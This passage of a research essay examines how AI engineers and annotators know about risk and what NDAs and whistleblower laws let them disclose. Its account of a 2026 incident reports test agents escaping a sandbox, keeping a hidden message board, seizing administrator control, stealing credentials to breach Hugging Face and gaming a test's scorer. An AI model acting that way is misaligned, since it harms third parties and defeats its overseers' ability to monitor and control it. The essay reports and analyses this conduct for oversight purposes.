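Brazil later required companies to draw up risk maps, though a company can display a map without letting anyone dispute what it shows. Muniz and colleagues call the requirement an advance, but they suspect that the technique may have survived without the principles behind it.

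### Turin and the workerists

Graziano calls Oddone's method "co-inquiry", and it resembles Alquati's co-research in its reliance on group discussion and close description of the job. Oddone admitted that he had at first treated workers only as informants. But he worked with the CGIL, the left-wing union confederation whose links with *Quaderni Rossi* collapsed in 1962. Altronovecento's *L'ambientalismo operaio* describes how the CGIL's welfare body, which had traditionally handled compensation claims, spread his approach across the country.

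The Turin model influenced the workerists at Porto Marghera, the petrochemical complex near Venice, but they were wary of it. In their 1971 pamphlet *Contro la nocività* ("Against Noxiousness"), they distinguished the harm done by fumes and noise from the harm done by capitalist work as such. They wanted shorter hours for everyone, including people in departments with no toxic substances. Graziano explains that they feared practical improvements would crowd out larger ambitions, and that already exhausted workers would get the extra job of designing the remedies.

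The second worry is fair, and it would apply to any inquiry that expects annotators to do research after a shift. But Oddone's narrower approach was more useful for finding hazards, because nobody can work out which machine to enclose from the idea that all work is harmful.

### Telling NASA about a near miss

American aviation gets safety information from its workers very differently. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

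In 1975 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme, which received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA itself received the reports. The union suggested NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. The FAA paid for it and NASA ran it.

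According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, each report has a strip at the top with the sender's name and address. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the sender with questions. They remove anything that could identify the sender, including company names (NASA, 2017), return the strip as proof of reporting, and eventually destroy the original. The system is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows who the sender is long enough to ask follow-up questions.

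The strip can save a pilot's licence. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it will not fine or suspend her, provided that:

- she broke the rule by accident
- the event involved no crime or aircraft accident, and did not show her to be unqualified
- the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

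This immunity covers only the person who files the report. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) explains that a captain can't cover the first officer in the same report, even with his permission. The immunity also applies only to the FAA's own penalties, so a similar promise from an AI regulator would not by itself stop a company from suing an engineer for breaking her contract.

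By the end of 2023, the ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Most of NASA's examples are modest. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. The markings met the official standard, so an inspector might well have passed them, but they could be hard to see in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction. Experts had missed both hazards. The ASRS has no authority to fix anything itself, so it depended on the airport and the FAA to act.

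The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as a valid statistical sample, which it is not. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is not evidence that flying became safer. The immunity probably skews the reports too, because it protects people who broke a rule by accident but not those who did so deliberately. If AI companies had the same system, it might collect many reports of honest mistakes but far fewer from people who had helped to cut a safety test short.

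The pilot and the foundry worker have different kinds of power. A pilot gets written legal protection, but NASA's analysts decide what her report means. They do some cross-checking by combining reports about the same event, without involving the people who wrote them. In the foundry, the workers produced the findings together, and the technicians agreed that the workers should choose where to take the air samples. The workers had no personal immunity and relied on their union and their numbers. Someone who could lose her job and be sued might reasonably prefer the pilot's arrangement, even though it gives her less say.

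### When the whole group is wrong

Workers exposed to the same hazard may also share mistaken beliefs about it. Verso Books' *Milk and toxic dust* mentions a CGIL leaflet from the 1950s in which workers demanded more milk to protect them from toxic dust. The leaflet predates Oddone's model, so it doesn't count as a failure of consensual validation, but a homogeneous group could easily have validated the belief that milk protected them. The handbook was partly an attempt to change another belief that many workers shared, that higher pay was a reasonable answer to a dangerous job.

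The foundry technicians acknowledged that they could not yet establish a precise link between the workplace and the symptoms the group had reported. Headaches have many causes, and an ear infection can also damage hearing, whereas silicosis comes only from work. The technicians proposed hearing tests, whose results would not depend on how many workers agreed. The workers would take one test after at least 16 hours' rest, another straight after a shift, and a third after a shift once the company had made repairs to reduce the noise. If the temporary hearing loss stayed the same, either the repairs had failed or the noise was not the cause.

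In 1972 the Italian Association of Industrial Hygiene officially recognised the "objective" value of workers' experience. This is reasonable for things people can see or hear, such as which machine is loudest, but much less convincing for slow diseases. Asbestos can cause cancer many years after exposure, so a group of healthy young workers could agree that nothing was wrong. A group that agrees can also overlook the one person who noticed something odd. NASA asks each crew member to report separately, because several accounts give a fuller picture.

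A team of AI engineers could make the same kind of error if they all trusted the same flawed safety test, and talking it over might only make them more confident. The foundry case suggests that the group's account should help decide what to measure, and that someone else should do the measuring. But that person would need access to the model, and an AI company could refuse it for much the same reason that Montedison gave, that its own staff already take care of safety.

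## What do AI engineers and annotators know about risk that outsiders do not?

Engineers see how a model behaves before release and what the company does about it. Annotators see the examples and rules that shape its behaviour. Hazards at an AI company are usually less obvious than the hammers in the Mirafiori foundry, which everyone on a shift could hear. A hazard might appear as a strange entry in a training log or a new instruction about which answers deserve low marks.

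Engineers' knowledge of risk is best documented for an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because the company later published dates for much of what its staff had noticed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. These agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet.

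According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble had started in training, when an agent that needed a missing file on 12 May left a note in Artifactory, a shared service for installing software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw both an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

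On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders handling the response didn't know existed. The agents had a new board the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they used it to share stolen credentials as they broke into Hugging Face.

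| What happened | Who at OpenAI knew at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May: agents start a message board and reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May | 5 August (the board); 26 August (what the team saw) |
| 27 June: an alert leads to the board | Responders and on-call staff, who let the run continue | 26 August |
| 4–5 July: agents crash Artifactory, and staff find the takeover | Responders and their leaders, who did not know about the board | By 26 August |
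| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody until 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |

Outsiders knew about the break-in at Hugging Face before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out about its agents' involvement on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the attack.

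So no OpenAI engineer could have warned anyone about the break-in while it was happening. But some staff had seen agents escape their restrictions seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, and the public didn't find out about that for three months. Even the message board's existence became public only when OpenAI gave an invited talk at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. In May, an agent leaving notes in a software service might have looked like a curiosity. On its web page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it keeps updating, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. Only later did it see the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways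 their developers did not intend. An engineer who had seen the notes in May might not have mentioned them if a researcher asked her about "risks" in June, but she might have if asked to describe an odd week at work.

Nobody knew part of the story until after the incident, when OpenAI searched its training records with improved monitoring tools. It found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and ways around the limits, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Even engineers who are free to talk can't describe a trend that nobody has measured.

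In September, it emerged that researchers who had reviewed the agents' activity had found that the agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI's August report had mentioned agents using exposed account credentials in May, but the company said it had no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

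### Tests, safeguards and incidents

Outsiders who read a test result often can't tell how much time the testers had or what the score meant. An anonymous OpenAI employee told *The Washington Post* that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said.

Some test scores need an insider to interpret them, such as those from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. To solve a task, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The agents worked out how to get the flag by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used the right flaw, so an agent that cheated could have appeared skilled at hacking. An engineer who had read the agents' transcripts would have known not to trust the score.

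Staff also know which protections are switched on. OpenAI deliberately left some of its usual safeguards off during the ExploitGym tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models also lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Turning off a filter is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but safety then depends on the sandbox and the remaining monitoring, and the people running the test are the ones who can say whether those worked.

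Employees sometimes know about incidents that executives have decided not to disclose. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff at an all-hands meeting that a hacker had got into its systems. It also told its board, but not the public or the FBI. According to *The New York Times*, which eventually reported the story, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual.

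Koch (2026) describes a more recent case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. It says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and that the company kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found out. The writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, but Congressman Pat Ryan made a related complaint. He said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' misbehaviour online, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

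Engineers may also know where a company's practice differs from its written policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous. In early 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one had not shown. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet that condition. Outsiders can argue about the framework's wording, but an engineer might know whether anyone at OpenAI read it that way before the release or only after critics complained.

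### What annotators see

Annotators see the harmful material that companies want their systems to recognise and the rules for labelling it, though they are unlikely to witness a break-in. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union, several of whose officers had moderated Facebook or TikTok posts for contractors. The paper mentions *Time* magazine's investigation of Sama, a contractor whose Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour classifying disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems.

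The same paper describes a problem that affects safety as well as working conditions. Moderators in Africa often work from guidelines written for English-speaking Western markets, which don't account for the politics and languages of the moderators' own countries. Their decisions become training data for automated filters. A moderator may know that a local phrase incites violence but have to choose the wrong label because the guidelines have no suitable category for it. The filter then has no good example to learn from.

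This is good evidence that moderators know about gaps in the rules. It is weaker evidence of how often those gaps end up in a finished filter, because the paper's questionnaire of 81 workers mainly covers their pay, contracts and working conditions.

Annotators also know when instructions change. If a worker has to mark an answer unsafe on Monday but may accept the same answer on Friday, one dataset can contain labels based on two definitions of "safe". Someone who tests the finished model might notice that it has become more permissive, but wouldn't know whether the AI company had chosen this or a contractor had passed on the instructions incorrectly.

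Time limits cause a similar problem. A rater with three minutes to judge an answer about drug doses can tell whether it reads well, but probably can't check the dose. She still has to enter a score, and in the data that score looks the same as one from someone who spent half an hour with a medical reference book.

When several people label the same item, a company may keep only the majority's answer. Suppose one rater in five would recognise a coded threat, and three raters judge each message independently. The chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The chance that two or more do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent. So in nearly four out of five cases where somebody spotted the threat, the message would be labelled as containing none. Companies use majorities because a lone rater is sometimes wrong. But an outvoted rater may remember the message even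 if the company has deleted her answer.

Many annotators don't know what their work is for. A worker who writes requests for dangerous instructions might be helping to train a model to refuse them, testing whether it already does, or even helping to train it to comply. She can describe the task accurately without knowing whether it is cause for alarm.

### Why nobody sees the whole

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents pooled everything they found, but the staff did not. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff heard about it in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage knew of neither. These people all worked for the same company, and no NDA stopped them from talking to one another.

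This is a reason to consider group discussion as well as confidential interviews. If the May team, the June responders and the July responders had spent an hour describing their work to one another, somebody might well have connected the board with the takeover of Artifactory. But employees at a large company make thousands of odd observations that lead nowhere, and nobody could have known in advance which three teams to bring together.

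Annotators are further apart. Pidoux and colleagues describe a supply chain that industry secrecy has kept opaque, with 17 major firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. To map it, the union's members each gathered information about different companies, starting from their own experience. A data scientist combined the results, and the group discussed and corrected the map at weekly meetings. No member needed to know the whole chain beforehand. But a map of who works for whom is easier to check than a suspicion about a model, and the group did not include the engineers who use the labels.

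### Three accounts of an invented model

Imagine that a company is about to release a model that answers questions about medicines. Three people who have never met each know one thing about it:

- An annotator received new instructions in March. They told her to give lower marks to answers that refuse a request.
- A test engineer knows that the model passed a test for dangerous advice in February. Her team has not repeated it.
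- A product engineer knows that the release will go ahead without the filter that usually checks answers. The filter is slow, and the model passed its safety test.

Together, the accounts suggest that the company trained the model to refuse less after testing it, then removed the filter because of an outdated test result. Each account alone is not very alarming, since too many refusals are annoying, teams don't repeat every test, and slow filters are a real problem.

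Combined, these accounts could also be badly misleading, because the story they form is more alarming than any one of them and less likely to be true. The annotator doesn't know which model her ratings are for, so they may have been used for a different one. Another team may have repeated the test in April. If each of the three links in the story has a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent.

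The accounts may not be independent either. If the product engineer heard about the February test from the test engineer over lunch, their agreement about it proves very little. A group discussion can make this harder to notice, because after an hour people may no longer remember who saw something and who only heard about it. It would help if, before the discussion, each person wrote down what she had seen herself. The group could then try to turn its suspicion into a question with a definite answer, such as which version of the model took the test and on what date.

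### What outsiders can already find out

Anyone with access to a released model can test it. Companies also publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety test results and can include unflattering facts. Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI acknowledges, in a document it published on GPT-6 Astra, that the model is harder to monitor. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so the public could not test it.

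Outside investigators can sometimes see much more. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke to staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Most already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as proper solutions.

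No engineer could have supplied that from memory, but the investigation had limits too. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, called the AI tools the investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI had also asked them to look only at 7–13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI later dismissed a researcher who had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators, which may make its staff more cautious with future investigators.

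Governments also receive some information. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

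Victims can also report an incident if they notice it. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done to its servers, but it could not have known about the message board's early weeks or the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen.

For much of this, logs and tests are better evidence than anyone's memory. Workers are most useful for explaining decisions. OpenAI's technical report includes the on-call staff's advice on 27 June but gives no reason for it. The staff may have thought the sandbox was secure, been reluctant to interrupt an important test, or not understood what they were looking at. The report also leaves out whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone and, if so, what answer it got.

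## What do the agreements forbid, and what does the law permit anyway?

Somebody at OpenAI presumably knows why the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June 2026. Whether she may explain it depends partly on what she signed. It also depends on whom she tells, probably more than many engineers realise, because most of the laws that can override an NDA protect disclosures only to certain people or organisations.

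### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox broke the news that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred signatories from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, according to Vox, so a former employee might not have been able to tell a researcher why she wouldn't talk.

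Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms, and said it would leave them out of future contracts. His refusal worked, but he had to be willing to lose the money, and nobody knows how many of his colleagues weighed the same choice and signed.

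LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the law that had let OpenAI offer these contracts did not change. Another company could still offer similar contracts.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to provide, among other things, a way to take concerns anonymously to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A co-research team might hope to be that organisation, but the letter gave nobody any legal rights.

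### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In October 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, had resigned that year over the company's military work. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and she decided to ignore it. She told Breese (*‘Nice face of the devil’*, 2026) that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different".

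Her British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026), summarising a *Washington Post* report of 3 November, says dozens of them joined an internal discussion about it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one who thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

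A Google executive told the staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing ones are unchanged. The staff want those rewritten too. (The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes them as petitioning their bosses, while Radar Digital mentions only the discussion and the demand.)

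The executive's promise has some value, because English courts sometimes stop a company from going back on a promise not to enforce a contractual right once people have relied on it. But this promise covers only former staff, and an inquiry would particularly want to hear from current staff, who know about recent events.

The discussion resembled a small workers' inquiry. Each person already had a copy of the clause, but it came into dispute only after they read their contracts and discussed them together.

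### What annotators sign

Some annotators' agreements forbid them even to name the client. Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) that moderators at Cognizant, a contractor in Phoenix, had promised not to discuss their work for Facebook or acknowledge that Facebook was Cognizant's client.

An annotator hired through a contractor may face legal claims from two companies. She signed her agreement with the contractor, but the information may belong to the AI company, which could bring its own trade secrets claim. The contractor also has a strong reason to enforce the agreement, since it could lose the client over a leak.

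As written, these agreements may cover everything about the job, including pay, targets and the material that gives workers nightmares. But the law gives workers the most freedom to talk about those three subjects.

### Who may hear what

The table below is a rough guide for an engineer employed in California in December 2026. "Safety staff" means "covered employees" under California law, a group that may be quite small.

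| Listener | Pay and working conditions | A serious risk that breaks no law | A trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-worker | Yes | Safety staff may tell a colleague with authority to investigate, if the risk is catastrophic; otherwise company rules apply | Only if the company lets that colleague know it |
| Own lawyer | Yes | Usually, to get legal advice | Yes, in confidence and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
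| Employer's own channel | Yes | Protection for safety staff, if the risk is catastrophic; little for others | Usually, if the recipient may know it |
| Regulator | Yes | Protection for safety staff, if the risk is catastrophic; little for others | Yes, on the same terms as for a lawyer |
| Researcher | Usually | No specific protection | No |
| Public | Usually | No specific protection | No |

### Telling a co-worker

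Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Two engineers may therefore compare their hours, pay and contracts. An NDA that forbids this is generally unlawful. An employee who is punished for ignoring it must first file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, normally within six months, and can't go straight to court.

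Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code also bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions and from punishing those who discuss them. The section doesn't limit whom employees may tell, but it doesn't protect the disclosure of trade secrets or other proprietary information.

These laws give little protection to workers who speak up for other people's sake. In a 2004 case, *Waters of Orchard Park*, two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat. The Board decided that the labour act did not protect the call, because they made it for the residents' sake and it did not concern their own working conditions. An engineer who speaks out because a model might harm the public has much the same problem.

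However, some facts about working conditions also bear on AI risks. "We had three days for a test that used to take two weeks" describes a workload, but it would also interest anyone who relies on the test. The same is true when an annotator says they have three minutes to judge an answer about drug doses. A worker who talks about deadlines and staffing is in a much stronger legal position than one who talks about the test's results.

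Section 7 does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. Senior engineers, who have the widest view, may count as supervisors if they direct other people's work. Annotators, who have the least power, could also be excluded because many platforms treat them as contractors.

Colleagues might be able to discuss a dangerous model without breaking an NDA if everyone in the room is allowed to know the facts. That condition is no longer met if an outside researcher joins the meeting.

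### Telling a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". LawAI concludes that the exception does not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

Still, an engineer often won't know whether her company has broken the law until she asks a lawyer. If the company skipped a test but told investors that it had run one, what she saw as only a safety problem may also be grounds for a securities case. A lawyer who hears the whole story can spot this, so it makes sense for her to see one before she talks to any researcher.

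Co-research would complicate that meeting. Conversations between lawyer and client are normally confidential, even from a court, but they can lose that protection if a colleague or an outside researcher is present. A lawyer who works for the research team may also have to put the team's interests ahead of the participant's. An inquiry with enough money could pay for separate legal advice for each participant.

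### Telling the employer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for safety reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers must send summaries to their directors and officers every quarter, except when a report implicates them.

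The law also protects people who use the channel, within narrow limits. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced on Public.Law, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies. It's much less clear whether the definition covers someone who maintains a software service like Artifactory, even if she is the first to notice agents leaving notes in it.

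Early drafts covered contractors, but late amendments narrowed who could claim protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. California has a strict test for classifying workers as contractors, so a few people labeled contractors may legally be employees. Most annotators at outsourcing firms would still have trouble showing that they were responsible for managing an AI company's critical safety incidents.

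The risk must also be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Only certain kinds of event count, such as a model evading its developer's control.

An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May 2026 could have made a decent argument that this was the kind of event the law covers, since the agents had escaped their restrictions. It would have been harder to argue that the risk was large enough, because she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that some notes in a software service pointed to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. Few careful engineers would have been ready to say so, and their caution would have left them with less protection.

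LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. Every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the act, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An ordinary engineer might therefore be protected for reporting that the company published a safety procedure and then ignored it.

Lawyers disagree about what a covered employee could win if her company punished her. Greenberg Traurig, writing for employers, thinks she could sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at a whistleblower firm, criticizes the law for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost income or distress. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts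 that the ambiguity will lead to more litigation. This uncertainty offers little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to risk her salary.

### Telling an American regulator

SB 53 bans contracts that stop a covered employee from telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. Under the bill text in the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, the employee's report is exempt from public records requests. It is unknown how many people have used this route. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027.

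Other Californian employees depend mostly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that are legal. Its penalties are also small compared with what frontier engineers earn. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* puts the maximum at $10,000 per employee for each violation.

Illinois and New York are among the states that go further, and neither sets a 50-casualty threshold. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and New York has a similar test.

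The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply this standard nationwide. It would also cover security flaws that could let someone steal a company's models. Employees could not sign away their rights under it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

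Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill version extended protection to contractors, but according to Bloomberg Government's commentary, the original bill already covered independent contractors. The difference matters to annotators because many of them are employed by a contractor and are not contractors themselves.

No federal law of this kind appears to have been in force by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier models in Congress and note that none would override stronger state laws. That is favorable to SB 53, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI.

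A federal rule overrides NDAs when people contact the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about a possible securities violation. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede them from contacting SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

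After the 2024 controversy, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC and argued that the company's NDAs broke the agency's rules. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so an engineer reporting a dangerous model would have to connect it to something the company had told investors.

### Telling a regulator in Europe or Kenya

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The directive covers employees, self-employed workers, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, so an annotator at an outsourcing firm in Portugal could qualify. A company cannot rely on an NDA against a person who had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was necessary to reveal a breach. If she meets the directive's conditions, she may also lawfully disclose a trade secret in the report.

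The directive still covers broken rules, but it includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Paris who sees her company ignore a serious danger may therefore be able to name a legal duty it has neglected, in cases where an engineer in San Francisco with the same evidence could not.

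The directive also generally gives the person who receives a report seven days to acknowledge it and three months to say what is being done. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites these deadlines as a precedent, because people who hear nothing may feel powerless and go to the public.

Kenya, where contractors have employed many annotators and moderators, has weaker and less specific protections. Article 41 of its constitution gives every worker the right to join a union and take part in its activities. The Employment Act of 2007 makes it unfair to dismiss someone for belonging to a union or for making a well-founded complaint against the employer. A moderator therefore has a reasonable legal basis for discussing work targets and trauma with the African Content Moderators Union.

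For wider dangers, her best protection may be section 16 of Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016, which forbids penalising people for disclosing confidential information in the public interest. Its examples include violations of law and human rights. But no provision specifically protects warnings about AI, and it's uncertain how a court would treat a moderator's claim that a filter would miss incitement in another country. Trade secrets are protected mainly by contract and the general law of confidence. Even a good legal argument may not help a worker whose contract ends next month.

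### Telling a researcher

None of the American whistleblower laws described above protects someone for telling a co-research team about a dangerous model. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill also would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Lawmakers have mostly tried to get information to officials who can act on it, and have had little reason to consider engineers and academics who want to work out together what it means.

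The law treats working conditions differently. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that employees may seek better conditions through channels outside their own workplace. A co-research project in which engineers study their workload in order to change it fits that description quite well, and in California they could also invoke section 232.5. The Italian researchers' insistence on linking research to action could thus be a legal advantage. But employees who criticise their company's product without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute can lose this protection, as television technicians in North Carolina did in a 1953 Supreme Court case over leaflets attacking their station's programmes.

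Britain probably comes closest to protecting conversation about safety itself. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety. She doesn't have to identify a broken law. Any agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, and this would apply to Google's clause.

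The British act again makes it easiest to disclose to the employer, a lawyer and certain official bodies. It also allows disclosures to other people under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She usually also needs a reason for going to someone else, such as having already told her employer, and it must be reasonable to tell that particular person.

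If a DeepMind engineer reported a danger internally without result and then told a careful research team, a tribunal might find that the law protected her disclosure. But she would find out only after the company had acted against her. Co-research also involves months of conversation, and a tribunal would judge each disclosure separately. It might protect her first disclosure but not a later one in which she mentions a colleague's unrelated project.

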